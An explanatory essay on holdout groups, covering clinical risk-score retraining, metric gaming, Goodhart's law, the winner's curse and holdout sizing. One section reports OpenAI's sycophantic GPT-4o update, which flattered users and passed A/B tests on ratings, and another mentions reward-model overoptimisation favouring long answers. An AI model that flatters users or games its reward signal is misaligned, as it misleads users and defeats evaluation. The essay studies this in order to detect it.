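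### Retraining a medical score on a holdout

Liley and colleagues suggested a holdout in two short paragraphs, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, developed the idea in full. They write f<sub>t</sub>(x) for the risk of a patient with characteristics x at time t under ordinary care, with no score, and g<sub>t</sub>(x) for the risk when doctors have a score and act on it. The score should estimate f<sub>t</sub>, because that shows who needs extra attention. But patients with a score only provide data about g<sub>t</sub>, and many versions of f<sub>t</sub> are compatible with the same g<sub>t</sub>, so we can't identify the right one by collecting more of this data.

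The main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has some risks too, so doctors don't give it to everyone. The ASPRE score uses measurements from early pregnancy to help them choose. In a deliberately exaggerated illustration, one group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin on their own judgement. With the score, nearly all of them get aspirin and the risk falls to 2%. A naive update then scores them at 2%. Reassured, doctors withhold even the aspirin they would have given before the score existed, and the risk rises to 70%, which is higher than it was under ordinary care.

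Training on women who had a score but did not get aspirin is not a substitute for a deliberate holdout, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain in a 2023 preprint. The holdout is supposed to show ordinary care without a score, and ordinary care includes aspirin for some women. Women who went without it are also a selected group, because doctors left them untreated for a reason, often a low score. In the hospital example, the hospital treated everyone who scored 50%, so the untreated group includes no patients of that type.

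Occasionally a holdout can arise by itself, as when some doctors never use the score. Their patients could serve as the holdout if both the doctors and the patients are typical. That is a strong assumption, since doctors who avoid a new tool may well differ from the rest in other ways.

### How the costs grow

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare strategies by how many more bad outcomes each leads to than perfect knowledge of f<sub>t</sub> would. They prove that with a holdout this number can grow as slowly as N<sup>2/3</sup>, where N is the number of patients per unit of time. If the hospital updates naively or never updates, it grows at least in proportion to N.

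The number 2/3 comes from balancing three costs. Take a million patients, and suppose the hospital updates the score 100 times per unit of time, each time with 100 patients in the holdout:

- The holdouts contain 100 × 100 = 10,000 patients, who go without the score.
- A score trained on 100 patients has an average squared error proportional to 1/100. Over a million patients, this costs some multiple of 10,000.
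- Between updates the true risks drift for 1/100 of the time unit, which again costs some multiple of 10,000.

All three are proportional to 10,000, which is 1,000,000<sup>2/3</sup>. Updating more often would leave more patients without a score, while updating less often would leave the score further out of date.

The proof for naive updating is based on two consecutive periods. If the current score is inaccurate, it harms patients in the current period. If it is accurate, doctors prevent many bad outcomes, so the records differ sharply from the untreated risks, and the next score, fitted to those records, is inaccurate. Each pair of periods therefore has some minimum harm per patient, which doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows.

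To achieve the N<sup>2/3</sup> rate, the hospital has to update the score more often as the population grows. Eight times as many patients would require updates twice as often. Few health services could do this, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that the European Union treats each update as a new score that needs approval. On a fixed schedule, the cost with a holdout also grows in proportion to N, because the score goes out of date between updates. Even then, with short enough intervals and enough patients, the holdout's cost approaches that of a hypothetical alternative in which untreated outcomes are known without leaving anyone untreated, while naive updating and never updating still have higher costs.

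The theorems assume that untreated risks drift gradually and unpredictably, that doctors prevent more bad outcomes the more accurate the score is, and that the score's error falls in proportion to one over the number of training cases. If the model is too simple for its error to fall this way, the harm with a holdout also grows in proportion to N.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' result depends mostly on a further condition, that nobody can work out f<sub>t</sub> from the records of people who had a score. They prove the result against any alternative whose error never disappears, which is hardly surprising, since a permanent error per patient adds up to a total loss proportional to the number of patients. The important claim is that practically every method without a holdout has such an error. They don't prove this in general, but argue that doctors' decisions are too complicated for anyone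 to tell how far each one was due to the score.

### How large should the holdout be?

A small holdout gives a poor score to everyone else, and a large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of a holdout of n people as

ℓ(n) = k<sub>1</sub>n + k<sub>2</sub>(n)(N − n)

N is now the total number of people for whom the hospital could use the score before the next update. The average cost for someone in the holdout is k<sub>1</sub>, and k<sub>2</sub>(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The formula has a single minimum under fairly mild conditions. A score based on almost no data must be worse than none, a score based on enough data must be better than none, and each extra training case must help, but less than the one before. The slope of the cost is

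ℓ′(n) = [k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>(n)] + k<sub>2</sub>′(n)(N − n)

The bracket is the cost of moving one more person into the holdout. The rest is the benefit to everyone else of a slightly better score, which is negative because it reduces the total cost. At n = 0 both parts are negative, so a larger holdout reduces the total cost. At n = N nobody outside the holdout is left to benefit, and the slope is positive. The slope rises steadily in between, so it crosses zero once.

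Suppose that, compared with using a perfect score, going without a score causes one extra bad outcome per 100 people, and using a score trained on a holdout of n people causes one extra per n people. For a population of a million, the best holdout is then 10,000 people, with about 100 extra bad outcomes inside the holdout and 100 outside. Halving or doubling the holdout raises the total from about 200 to about 250. For this type of learning curve, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four million people would need a holdout of 20,000. Large populations can therefore hold out a much smaller fraction of people.

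For the ASPRE score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is about 400,000. They also assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk. A method that assumes a particular shape for the learning curve gives a best holdout size of 12,684 pregnancies (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556), and a more flexible method gives 13,313. In the 2023 preprint, the first method gave 10,271 (8,103 to 12,438). The recommended size is still around 10,000 in the published paper's abstract, but about 12,000 in its text.

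These differences hardly matter, because the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases changes very little near its minimum. The two methods give expected totals of 8,177 and 8,164 cases over the five years. If in doubt, the hospital should choose the larger holdout, since expected cases can rise steeply when the holdout is too small but rise at most in proportion to its size when it is too large.

The holdout would include about 12,700 pregnancies, or 3% of the five-year total. It should come late in the period rather than being spread across it, so that the new score reflects recent risks. If it took up the final year, roughly one pregnancy in six that year would go without a score.

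The calculation shows how to choose a holdout size, but the size it gives is much less certain. *ASPRE example*, a guide to the accompanying software, explains that the learning curve comes from synthetic data because the original training data were not available. The published paper puts the risk of pre-eclampsia at 2.354% in the holdout and 2.034% outside it, but the difference is not a reliable estimate of the score's benefit. The holdout figure builds on a study in which 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, while the figure for everyone else builds on data in which 2.5% did. Much of the gap may reflect this. If so, going without a score does less harm than the calculation assumes, and the best holdout would be larger.

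### When a holdout may not be worth it

The case for a holdout is weaker if the hospital records every treatment. An analyst could then estimate the risk with and without aspirin separately, ask doctors how often they would give it without a score, and combine the answers:

f(x) = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x, no score)

Here a is either aspirin or no aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues identify two obstacles. If doctors follow a fixed rule, every woman with the same characteristics gets the same treatment, so the records show the risk either with aspirin or without it, but not both. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* rejects inverse-propensity weighting for the same reason when a threshold decides who is treated. If doctors don't follow a fixed rule, their choices may depend on something they didn't record, which would distort the comparison.

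Both obstacles disappear if the hospital randomises some treatment decisions and records them. It could randomly leave one in ten high-scoring patients untreated and learn from them that the untreated risk is still 50%. But that is a holdout among high scorers, much like Stripe's release of blocked payments. Full records can make a holdout smaller or better targeted, and causal modelling may sometimes replace it, but only with further assumptions about how doctors decide.

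Slow drift is a stronger objection. If the untreated risks don't change, the old score stays right and the hospital should keep it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept this, although they show that naive updating would still do harm. Their theorems describe how costs grow in very large populations, so a particular hospital can't use them to determine whether its own drift is fast enough to justify a holdout.

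The easy case above gives a rough guide to when an update is worthwhile. With a million people, even the best holdout causes about 200 extra bad outcomes per update, so it is worthwhile only if keeping the old score would cause more than one extra bad outcome per 5,000 people. With 10,000 people, the best holdout contains about 1,000 of them and causes about 20 extra bad outcomes, which raises the threshold to one per 500. A small hospital may therefore do better to keep a slightly outdated score or share a holdout with other hospitals. New types of data can also be a reason to update, even if nothing has drifted.

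Finally, it may be unacceptable to leave even one person without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat this as an infinite k<sub>1</sub>, which rules out any holdout, and conclude that the hospital must then accept a less accurate score for everybody. They think a holdout is easier to defend for a condition like tooth decay, which ordinary care usually finds anyway. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss the ethics at length in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*.

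Liley and colleagues describe a way to update without a holdout by adding new scores to the old ones instead of replacing them. The hospital would keep treating patients according to the first score, fit a second score to the risk that remains, and offer more treatment to those who still score high. Each score then still describes risk under the conditions in which it was fitted. In a simplified model, this can bring everyone to nearly the same level of risk, but the total cost of treatment may be unlimited, and under other conditions the scores fluctuate chaotically. The analysis also assumes that the underlying risks don't drift, although drift is the usual reason for an update.

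Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tested the holdout in simulations, but some of them did not use one when they had to update a real score for emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Nobody had planned one, and there was little research on safe updating. Instead, they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a refitted one, which they considered satisfactory for a single update but not as a long-term policy. In the hospital example, this works well at first, because the old score of 50% is higher than the refitted score of 10%, so the treatment continues. But if the untreated risk later fell to 20% or rose to 70%, the refitted score would still reflect the much lower risk of treated patients, and the hospital would go on predicting 50%.

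## Which kinds of metric gaming does a holdout expose, and which does it miss?

The hospital examples assumed that the recorded outcome, a complication, was what the hospital cared about. A company that rewards a team for clicks or sales can't assume this, because its target metric M has two parts:

M = V + G

V is the part that reflects the goal, and G is the part that can rise without it. When a company compares the treated group with a holdout, it estimates the system's effect on M, which is the sum of the effects on the two parts:

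ΔM = ΔV + ΔG

Suppose an online shop wants to sell people things they are glad to own. Its recommendation system gets credit for $5 million of sales, because customers spent that much after clicking on a recommendation. The shop keeps some customers in a holdout without recommendations and finds that the system raises total sales by only $1 million. Customers would have spent the other $4 million anyway, so the holdout has removed that false credit. But it can't show how much of the $1 million went on things people were glad to own. The comparison would look the same whether it was $600,000 or all of it.

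### Credit for what would have happened anyway

The best-known measurement of false credit comes from eBay, which in 2012 used algorithms to bid for ads on more than 100 million search terms. Advertisers usually credit a search ad with whatever people buy soon after clicking on it. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) switched the ads off and measured the change in eBay's total sales.

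The first test covered ads shown on searches that included the word "eBay". In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for these ads on Yahoo! and Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google. A before-and-after comparison suggested that the change had reduced eBay's clicks from Microsoft by 5.6%. When the Google traffic was used to correct for seasonal changes, the estimated loss fell to 0.5%. People who searched for "ebay shoes" were already trying to reach eBay, and without the ad they clicked on the free link instead.

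The main experiment covered all the other search terms. For 60 days eBay stopped these ads in 68 of the 210 US market areas. It drew candidate areas at random and then picked those whose past sales had moved in step with the comparison areas, so the assignment was not purely random. Sales credited to the ads fell by more than 72% where eBay had stopped them, but the ads had added an estimated 0.66% to total sales, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

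Blake and colleagues also calculated the return on the money. A simple regression of sales on ad spending, similar to what many advertisers used, gave a return of 4,173%, or 1,632% after adjusting for area and date. For the experimental figure they used public estimates of $51 million a year in spending and $2,881 million in US revenue. The revenue that the ads brought in was then about

0.0066 / 1.0066 × $2,881 million ≈ $19 million

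eBay's estimated return on its ad spending was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. This suggests the ads failed to pay for themselves, and we can't rule out that they had no effect. The estimate is short-term and relies on a rough spending figure.

The ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. But most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who bought just as much without the ads. A team rewarded for credited sales has an incentive to aim its ads at those regular customers. Notifications have the same problem because the people most likely to tap on one may be about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that after Instagram began choosing notifications by their additional effect instead of their click rate, it sent far fewer of them with no decline in engagement.

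The eBay experiment would have made the ads look effective if the company had measured clicks. Clicks on free links did not replace most of the lost ad clicks, and studies at Google likewise found that about 89% of clicks on search ads would not have happened without the ads. But eBay's extra clicks produced almost no extra sales, so nearly all of the gain was G.

### Gains that reverse later

A gain can also be real when the company measures it but disappear later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Facebook sent one group of users only relevant notifications. These users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. A team judged on the first few weeks would have kept sending the irrelevant notifications. The paper doesn't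 give the size of either effect.

They give figures for another Facebook experiment, in which randomly chosen users had a news feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most other measures too. After two years they were less active than everyone else. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout.

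Advertising shows how such a reversal can come about. Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads and at first gets 10% more clicks. Users gradually learn that the ads are not worth much, and their willingness to click eventually falls by 12%, with half of that fall in the first month and half of the remainder in each month after it:

| Time since the change | Willingness to click | Total ad clicks |
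|---|---|---|
| First day | No change | +10% |
| Two weeks | −3.5% | +6.1% |
| One month | −6% | +3.4% |
| Two months | −9% | +0.1% |
| Eventually | −12% | −3.2% |

These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is realistic. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports on ten changes to the ads on Google's search pages. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

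An experiment left running can easily miss a slow change in how users behave, because the immediate effect of extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues first solved this by showing both groups the same ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. But they had to wait until the end for results, often for several months.

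Their second solution was to add a group drawn afresh every day from users who normally saw the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-term treated group saw the same new version, but the long-term group had been seeing it for weeks and the daily group was mostly new to it. A difference in clicking again showed what users had learned, and this time Google could watch the learning develop.

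Google identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on search ads at Google, think it's unlikely that the results only reflect the kind of person who keeps cookies for months. Ad quality predicted the changes well, and it's hard to see why it would predict a fault in the cookies. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

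Most participants in the workshop thought reversals were rare and overrepresented in published examples because they make better stories. Netflix looked at 200 experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

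This is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but less so about metric gaming. A two-month experiment would have been too short to show what happened in Facebook's two-year one. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very bad results early, so these rarely appear among the long ones. The reversals that the participants knew of were concentrated in content quality, pricing and games that charge their players too aggressively, all areas where a team can easily raise this quarter's metric at the users' expense.

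### Launches that add up to too much

A product team may test a hundred changes in a year, launch the ones that do well, and report the sum of their measured gains. That sum will be too high even if each experiment is sound, because chance tends to inflate the winners' results, as it does for the best of many thresholds tested on one log. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Lee and Shen (2018) studied its effect on such totals at the home-rental company Airbnb and proposed a correction in *Winner's Curse*.

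Let θ<sub>i</sub> be the true effect of change i, σ<sub>i</sub> the standard error of its measured effect, and c<sub>i</sub> the measured effect it needs for a launch. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reported total exceeds the true total on average by

Σ<sub>all</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> φ((c<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and the sum runs over all the experiments, including the ones that led to no launch.

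Suppose each of the hundred changes would really raise sales by 0.5%, and each experiment has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The team launches a change if its measured effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 17 changes pass, and on average they appear to raise sales by 1.25% each. The team reports a total gain of 21%, but the true gain is about 8.4%. If none of the changes had any effect, the team would still launch two or three of them and report a gain of about 2.9%.

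Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, but a team rewarded for the sum can increase it just by running more tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) explains that the bias doesn't average out, however many experiments the company adds up. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, warns that the inflated totals can also lead a company to give resources to the wrong teams.

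A holdout that receives none of the launches avoids the winner's curse, because the company measures their combined effect once, on data that played no part in choosing them. Collis reports in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook has kept such a group. Alternatively, the company can apply a Bayesian correction to the sum of the launches' estimated effects, as the Amazon paper recommends. This works if the company's assumptions about how large true effects tend to be are right. A holdout needs no such assumption, though its estimate of the total may be imprecise. The winner's curse can also return if the company compares twenty teams by their holdout results and gives the bonus to the best.

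### When the metric rises and the goal does not

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models to write responses that score well on a mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response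 and completed the release on 25 April, then began to withdraw the update three days later.

Nothing suggests that the randomisation was faulty. By the test's measure, people preferred the new model, and the effect on M was positive. But users can give a thumbs-up because an answer was helpful (V) or because it was flattering (G), and a comparison of ratings adds the two together. Ratings were also part of both the new reward signal and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to collect them was likely to do well in the test, however it earned them.

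In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer test would have helped only if people get tired of flattery. The gain would then have reversed, as the gain from irrelevant notifications did, and a year-long holdout would have exposed the problem. If people go on enjoying flattery, no holdout judged by their ratings would ever expose it. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly to find out which is true. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. This adds a second measure of the goal, which a hidden metric would do more systematically.

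*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that gave some social media users a mostly chronological feed instead of one ranked largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks and comments. Over three months in 2020, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Users in a chronological holdout that Twitter had kept since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Ranking by engagement therefore raises use of the platform, and the increase has lasted for years.

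A holdout that records only time spent does not measure whether users are better off. Many of the platform employees and researchers whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Time spent on either kind of post would count as success in such a holdout.

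The chronological feed also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, so it was not necessarily better. The usual ranking includes terms for quality, and users with a chronological feed lost some of that protection. Facebook could see this only because the experiment measured the quality of posts in both groups. A holdout can give a good estimate of the effect on any outcome the company measures in it, so measuring more outcomes is part of the solution. That helps only with problems somebody has thought of, and in OpenAI's case nobody had included a test for sycophancy.

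### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a metric can diverge from a goal when the metric is optimised. A holdout can expose or miss any of the four, depending on where the gap lies. If a team optimises one number and the company measures a different outcome in the holdout, the company can detect a gap between those two, but not between the measured outcome and the goal.

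| Variant | How the metric and the goal come apart | Example that a holdout exposes | Example that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for error in the metric | Launches that passed their tests partly by luck | A model that gets high ratings partly through flattery |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Notifications so frequent that users eventually leave | Notifications so frequent that users resent them but stay |
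| Causal | Acting on the metric does not affect the goal | Ads that raise eBay's clicks but not its sales, if eBay measures sales | A school that raises its grades by marking more generously |
| Adversarial | Other people have their own reasons to raise the metric | Applicants who improve their credit files but default as often as before, if the lender measures defaults | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

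Regressional gaming is the easiest to calculate. Suppose V and G are independent, each follows a normal distribution, and we measure both as differences from their averages. Among options with a score of M, the average value of V is

E[V | M] = M × σ<sub>V</sub>² / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>G</sub>²)

where σ<sub>V</sub>² and σ<sub>G</sub>² are the variances of V and G. If the two variances are equal, a version that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points better for the goal. What a holdout would show depends on what G is. If G is chance error in the first experiment, a new measurement won't repeat it, and the company will see a gain of about 5. If G is a lasting feature of the metric, such as people's liking for flattery, the company will see 10 again.

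This calculation implies that choosing a higher score always helps the goal a little, but whether it does depends on the distribution of G, the gap between the metric and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often G takes very large values. If such values are fairly common, the very highest scores may come almost entirely from G. A company that looks only at M in its holdout can't distinguish the two forms, because M goes up in both.

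Causal gaming often begins with a real correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models learn from a stand-in for human judgement, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and a product team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The higher day-7 number is then little evidence of activity on day 60. A holdout that ended after a week would show a success, so the company would need to run it for 60 days to see whether activity had changed by then.

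According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If the authorities had excluded some districts at random, counting dead cobras would have made the bounty look successful, while counting live ones would have exposed the fraud. But dead cobras are much easier to count, which is presumably why the authorities based the bounty on them.

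### Gaming the holdout itself

Once a company pays a team according to the difference between the treated group and the holdout, that difference becomes a target metric too. This is common on large platforms. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "holdback objective" for a team goal that the company measures against a holdout, typically over 6 to 12 months. There are at least three ways a team can increase the difference without improving the product.

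A team can make its results look better by leaving out users who responded badly. Suppose the treated group and the holdout each have 1,000 customers who would spend $10 a month without the new system. The system drives away 100 of the treated customers and gets the other 900 to spend $10.50. Average spending across the whole treated group is $9.45, a loss of 5.5%, but the team can report a gain of 5% if it counts only customers who are still active. Users can also be left out by accident. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments include too many very active users and may miss people who don't visit during the test.

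A team can also let the holdout's version become slow or faulty, which improves the measured result as much as a better product would. This may happen without anyone deciding to do it, because engineers have little reason to fix bugs in an old version that few people use and whose faults make their own work look good.

The third way is to choose the end date after seeing the results. If a system has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one. If the team looks at the accumulating data five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten looks. The end date also matters when the effect is real. In the advertising example above, a team that stopped after two weeks would report 6% more clicks from a change that eventually reduces them by 3%.

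*Pre-registration* prevents much of this. Before the experiment starts, the team writes down which users count, which outcome decides, when the experiment ends and how the analysis will work. It should normally count everyone assigned to either group, whether or not they stayed. If the team later has a good reason to depart from the plan, it can report both the planned and the revised results. But a plan does little about a neglected holdout, because the neglect happens afterwards and doesn't appear in the analysis.

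The company needs someone outside the team to assign the users, keep the holdout's version working and calculate the result. The choice of person matters because, as Blake and colleagues observe, advertising firms, publishers and even analytics consultants all gain when advertisers spend more. At the time, Google was advising its customers to calculate their return from the sales that followed clicks on their ads, which is close to the method that put eBay's return at over 4,000%. The experiment that contradicted that figure was run by a research group at eBay, which was paying for the ads.

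## How is a holdout designed, and what does it cost to run?

Designing a holdout starts with deciding what its members will go without. The narrowest choice is a single feature. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users off a new feature for more than a month after everyone else has it. They advise against doing this by default, because LinkedIn learned nothing from most of these holdouts. They recommend one when users need time to discover a feature or get used to it, or when the measured gain is so large that the company will include it in its financial forecasts.

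A wider holdout covers everything an organisation launches over some period. Coleman's *Introducing Holdouts* (2021) reports that Facebook's teams kept 1–5% of users away from all new features for half a year to measure the features' combined effect. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives the same range as typical. Spotify and Coleman's employer, Statsig, both sell software for experiments, so they have an interest in presenting holdouts as normal practice. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* reports that the shopping site excludes a larger share, 8% of its traffic, from all experiments each quarter. Etsy then shows a random half of that group all the quarter's launches at once and compares the two halves for several weeks.

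Etsy's method compares two groups with the same history, but it is less precise than comparing the whole holdout with everyone else. Comparing 4% of traffic with another 4% gives about 3.7 times the variance of comparing 8% with 92% over the same number of weeks. The method also measures only how people respond in the first weeks after they receive all the changes at once.

The widest holdouts withhold a whole system from a group of users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a group with nearly two million daily active accounts whose feed had no personalised ranking. Facebook has shown no news feed ads to 0.5% of its users since 2013.

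A holdout that withholds many changes at once measures their total effect but not how much each change contributed. Sigerson and colleagues add that the treated group's version keeps changing during the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to the final version. Etsy could run a separate holdout for each part of its site, but it would then have an estimate for each part instead of one for the total effect.

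Some changes are poor candidates for a holdout. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) advises against withholding bug fixes, since that means knowingly giving people a broken product. For changes that users can't see, it suggests a *backtest*, in which the company launches the change to everyone and later removes it for a small random group.

### What to randomise

The *unit of randomisation* is whatever the company assigns to one group or the other, such as a payment, a session, a person or a hospital. Small units provide more cases, but they can make the system inconsistent. If a company randomises single payments, a customer may get one suspicious payment through and have the next one blocked. Larger units are necessary when people use a feature together. Statsig gives the example of collaborative editing, which doesn't work for someone whose colleagues lack it, so a company should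 withhold it from whole organisations. Similarly, a doctor who sees risk scores for half of their patients may start to treat the other half differently, so a health service may have to randomise whole hospitals.

Facebook's ad holdout keeps people in the same group for years. Collis and his co-authors explain that when someone joins, the software runs the new user ID through a *hash function*, a fixed calculation whose result is effectively random, to determine whether that person will see ads in the news feed. The same ID always gives the same result, so nobody has to maintain a list of assignments. A company with several holdouts should add a different code to the ID for each one, or the same people will end up in all of them.

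A company can detect some problems with a holdout by checking that the groups have the intended sizes. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of 663 ad experiments on Facebook, used an exact binomial test for this. If a company assigns a million people with a 1% chance of being held out, it should find 10,000 in the holdout, give or take about 200. If it finds 9,500, something has probably removed people from the group or failed to record them, and the missing people may not be typical.

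### How many people to hold out

A holdout for retraining has to be large enough to train a good model, whereas a holdout for measurement has to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a warning system reduces complications from 12% to 10%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. Statisticians call the second number the *power* of the experiment. The holdout then needs about

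n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>c</sub>(1 − p<sub>c</sub>) + p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)/k] / (p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>)²

cases. The complication rates are p<sub>c</sub> in the holdout and p<sub>t</sub> in the treated group, and k is the number of treated cases for each one held out. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With equal groups, k is 1 and the service needs about 3,840 patients in each. If the treated group is vastly larger, the term with k almost disappears and about 2,070 held-out patients are enough.

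For a fixed population, equal groups give the most precise result. Xu and colleagues note that the variance is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share in one group, so a 5% holdout has about 5.3 times the variance of an even split. But an even split withholds the system from half the population. With a 5% holdout, the health service would need about 43,300 patients in total, of whom about 2,170 would go without warnings. With equal groups it would need 7,680, but 3,840 would go without. A large organisation can therefore get its answer while withholding the system from fewer people.

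The numbers rise quickly when effects are small or outcomes rare:

| Fall in the bad outcome | Cases in each of two equal groups | Held-out cases if the treated group is vastly larger |
|---|---|---|
| 12% to 10% | 3,840 | 2,070 |
| 12% to 11% | 15,970 | 8,290 |
| 1.2% to 1.0% | 42,700 | 23,300 |
| 0.12% to 0.10% | 431,000 | 235,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the outcome is ten times rarer and the proportional reduction is the same, the squared difference is a hundred times smaller but the variance is only about ten times smaller, so the holdout has to be more than ten times as large.

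A system that acts on few people has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues report that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affected less than 10% of active users. If the warning system issues warnings for only one patient in ten, and reduces their complications from 12% to 10%, the average effect over all patients is 0.2 percentage points. If the other patients also have a 12% complication rate, the service would need about 207,000 people in the holdout to detect that effect. The service could instead run the model on the holdout without showing the warnings, record which patients would have had one, and compare only those patients with the patients who were warned. This would require about 2,070 patients in the holdout who would have had a warning, or about 20,700 people in the holdout altogether.

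Small organisations can't simply copy the percentages that large platforms use. At a company with 20,000 customers, a 1% holdout contains 200 people. If 12% of them have the bad outcome, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the system's effect only if the system reduces the rate among the other customers to about 5.6% or less. Martini, a former manager at LinkedIn, also says that holdouts need a scale many organisations don't have.

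Even a company as large as Facebook can have too little data to detect small effects when the outcome comes from a survey. Collis and his co-authors asked users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. From 53,083 answers, they estimated that the median user wanted $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 in the group that saw ads. The difference was not significant, and the study had 80% power only for differences of at least $3.18, about a tenth of the median valuation. The ad-free group was also more likely to complete the survey (3.1% against 2.4%), so the two sets of respondents might not have been comparable despite random assignment. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

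### Do predictions change outcomes at all?

A holdout withholds predictions and the actions that follow from them. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a related experiment that an organisation can run before it has a model. It assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, lets people act on the prediction, and records what happens. A chi-squared test then checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. If they do, the predictions affect the outcomes. The predictions have to be random because a model would put different kinds of cases in the two groups, and the outcomes could then differ even if the predictions had no effect.

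If α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, the paper's estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>) − (α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>)²] / [2(α<sub>0</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>)²]

For rates of 12% and 10%, this gives about 1,880 cases per group, less than half of the 3,840 in the standard calculation. The results differ because Gower-Winter and Krempl set the chi-squared value that the average data would produce equal to 3.841, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Real data will produce a value above that threshold about half the time, so this sample size gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. For 80% power, the organisation would need roughly double the paper's numbers.

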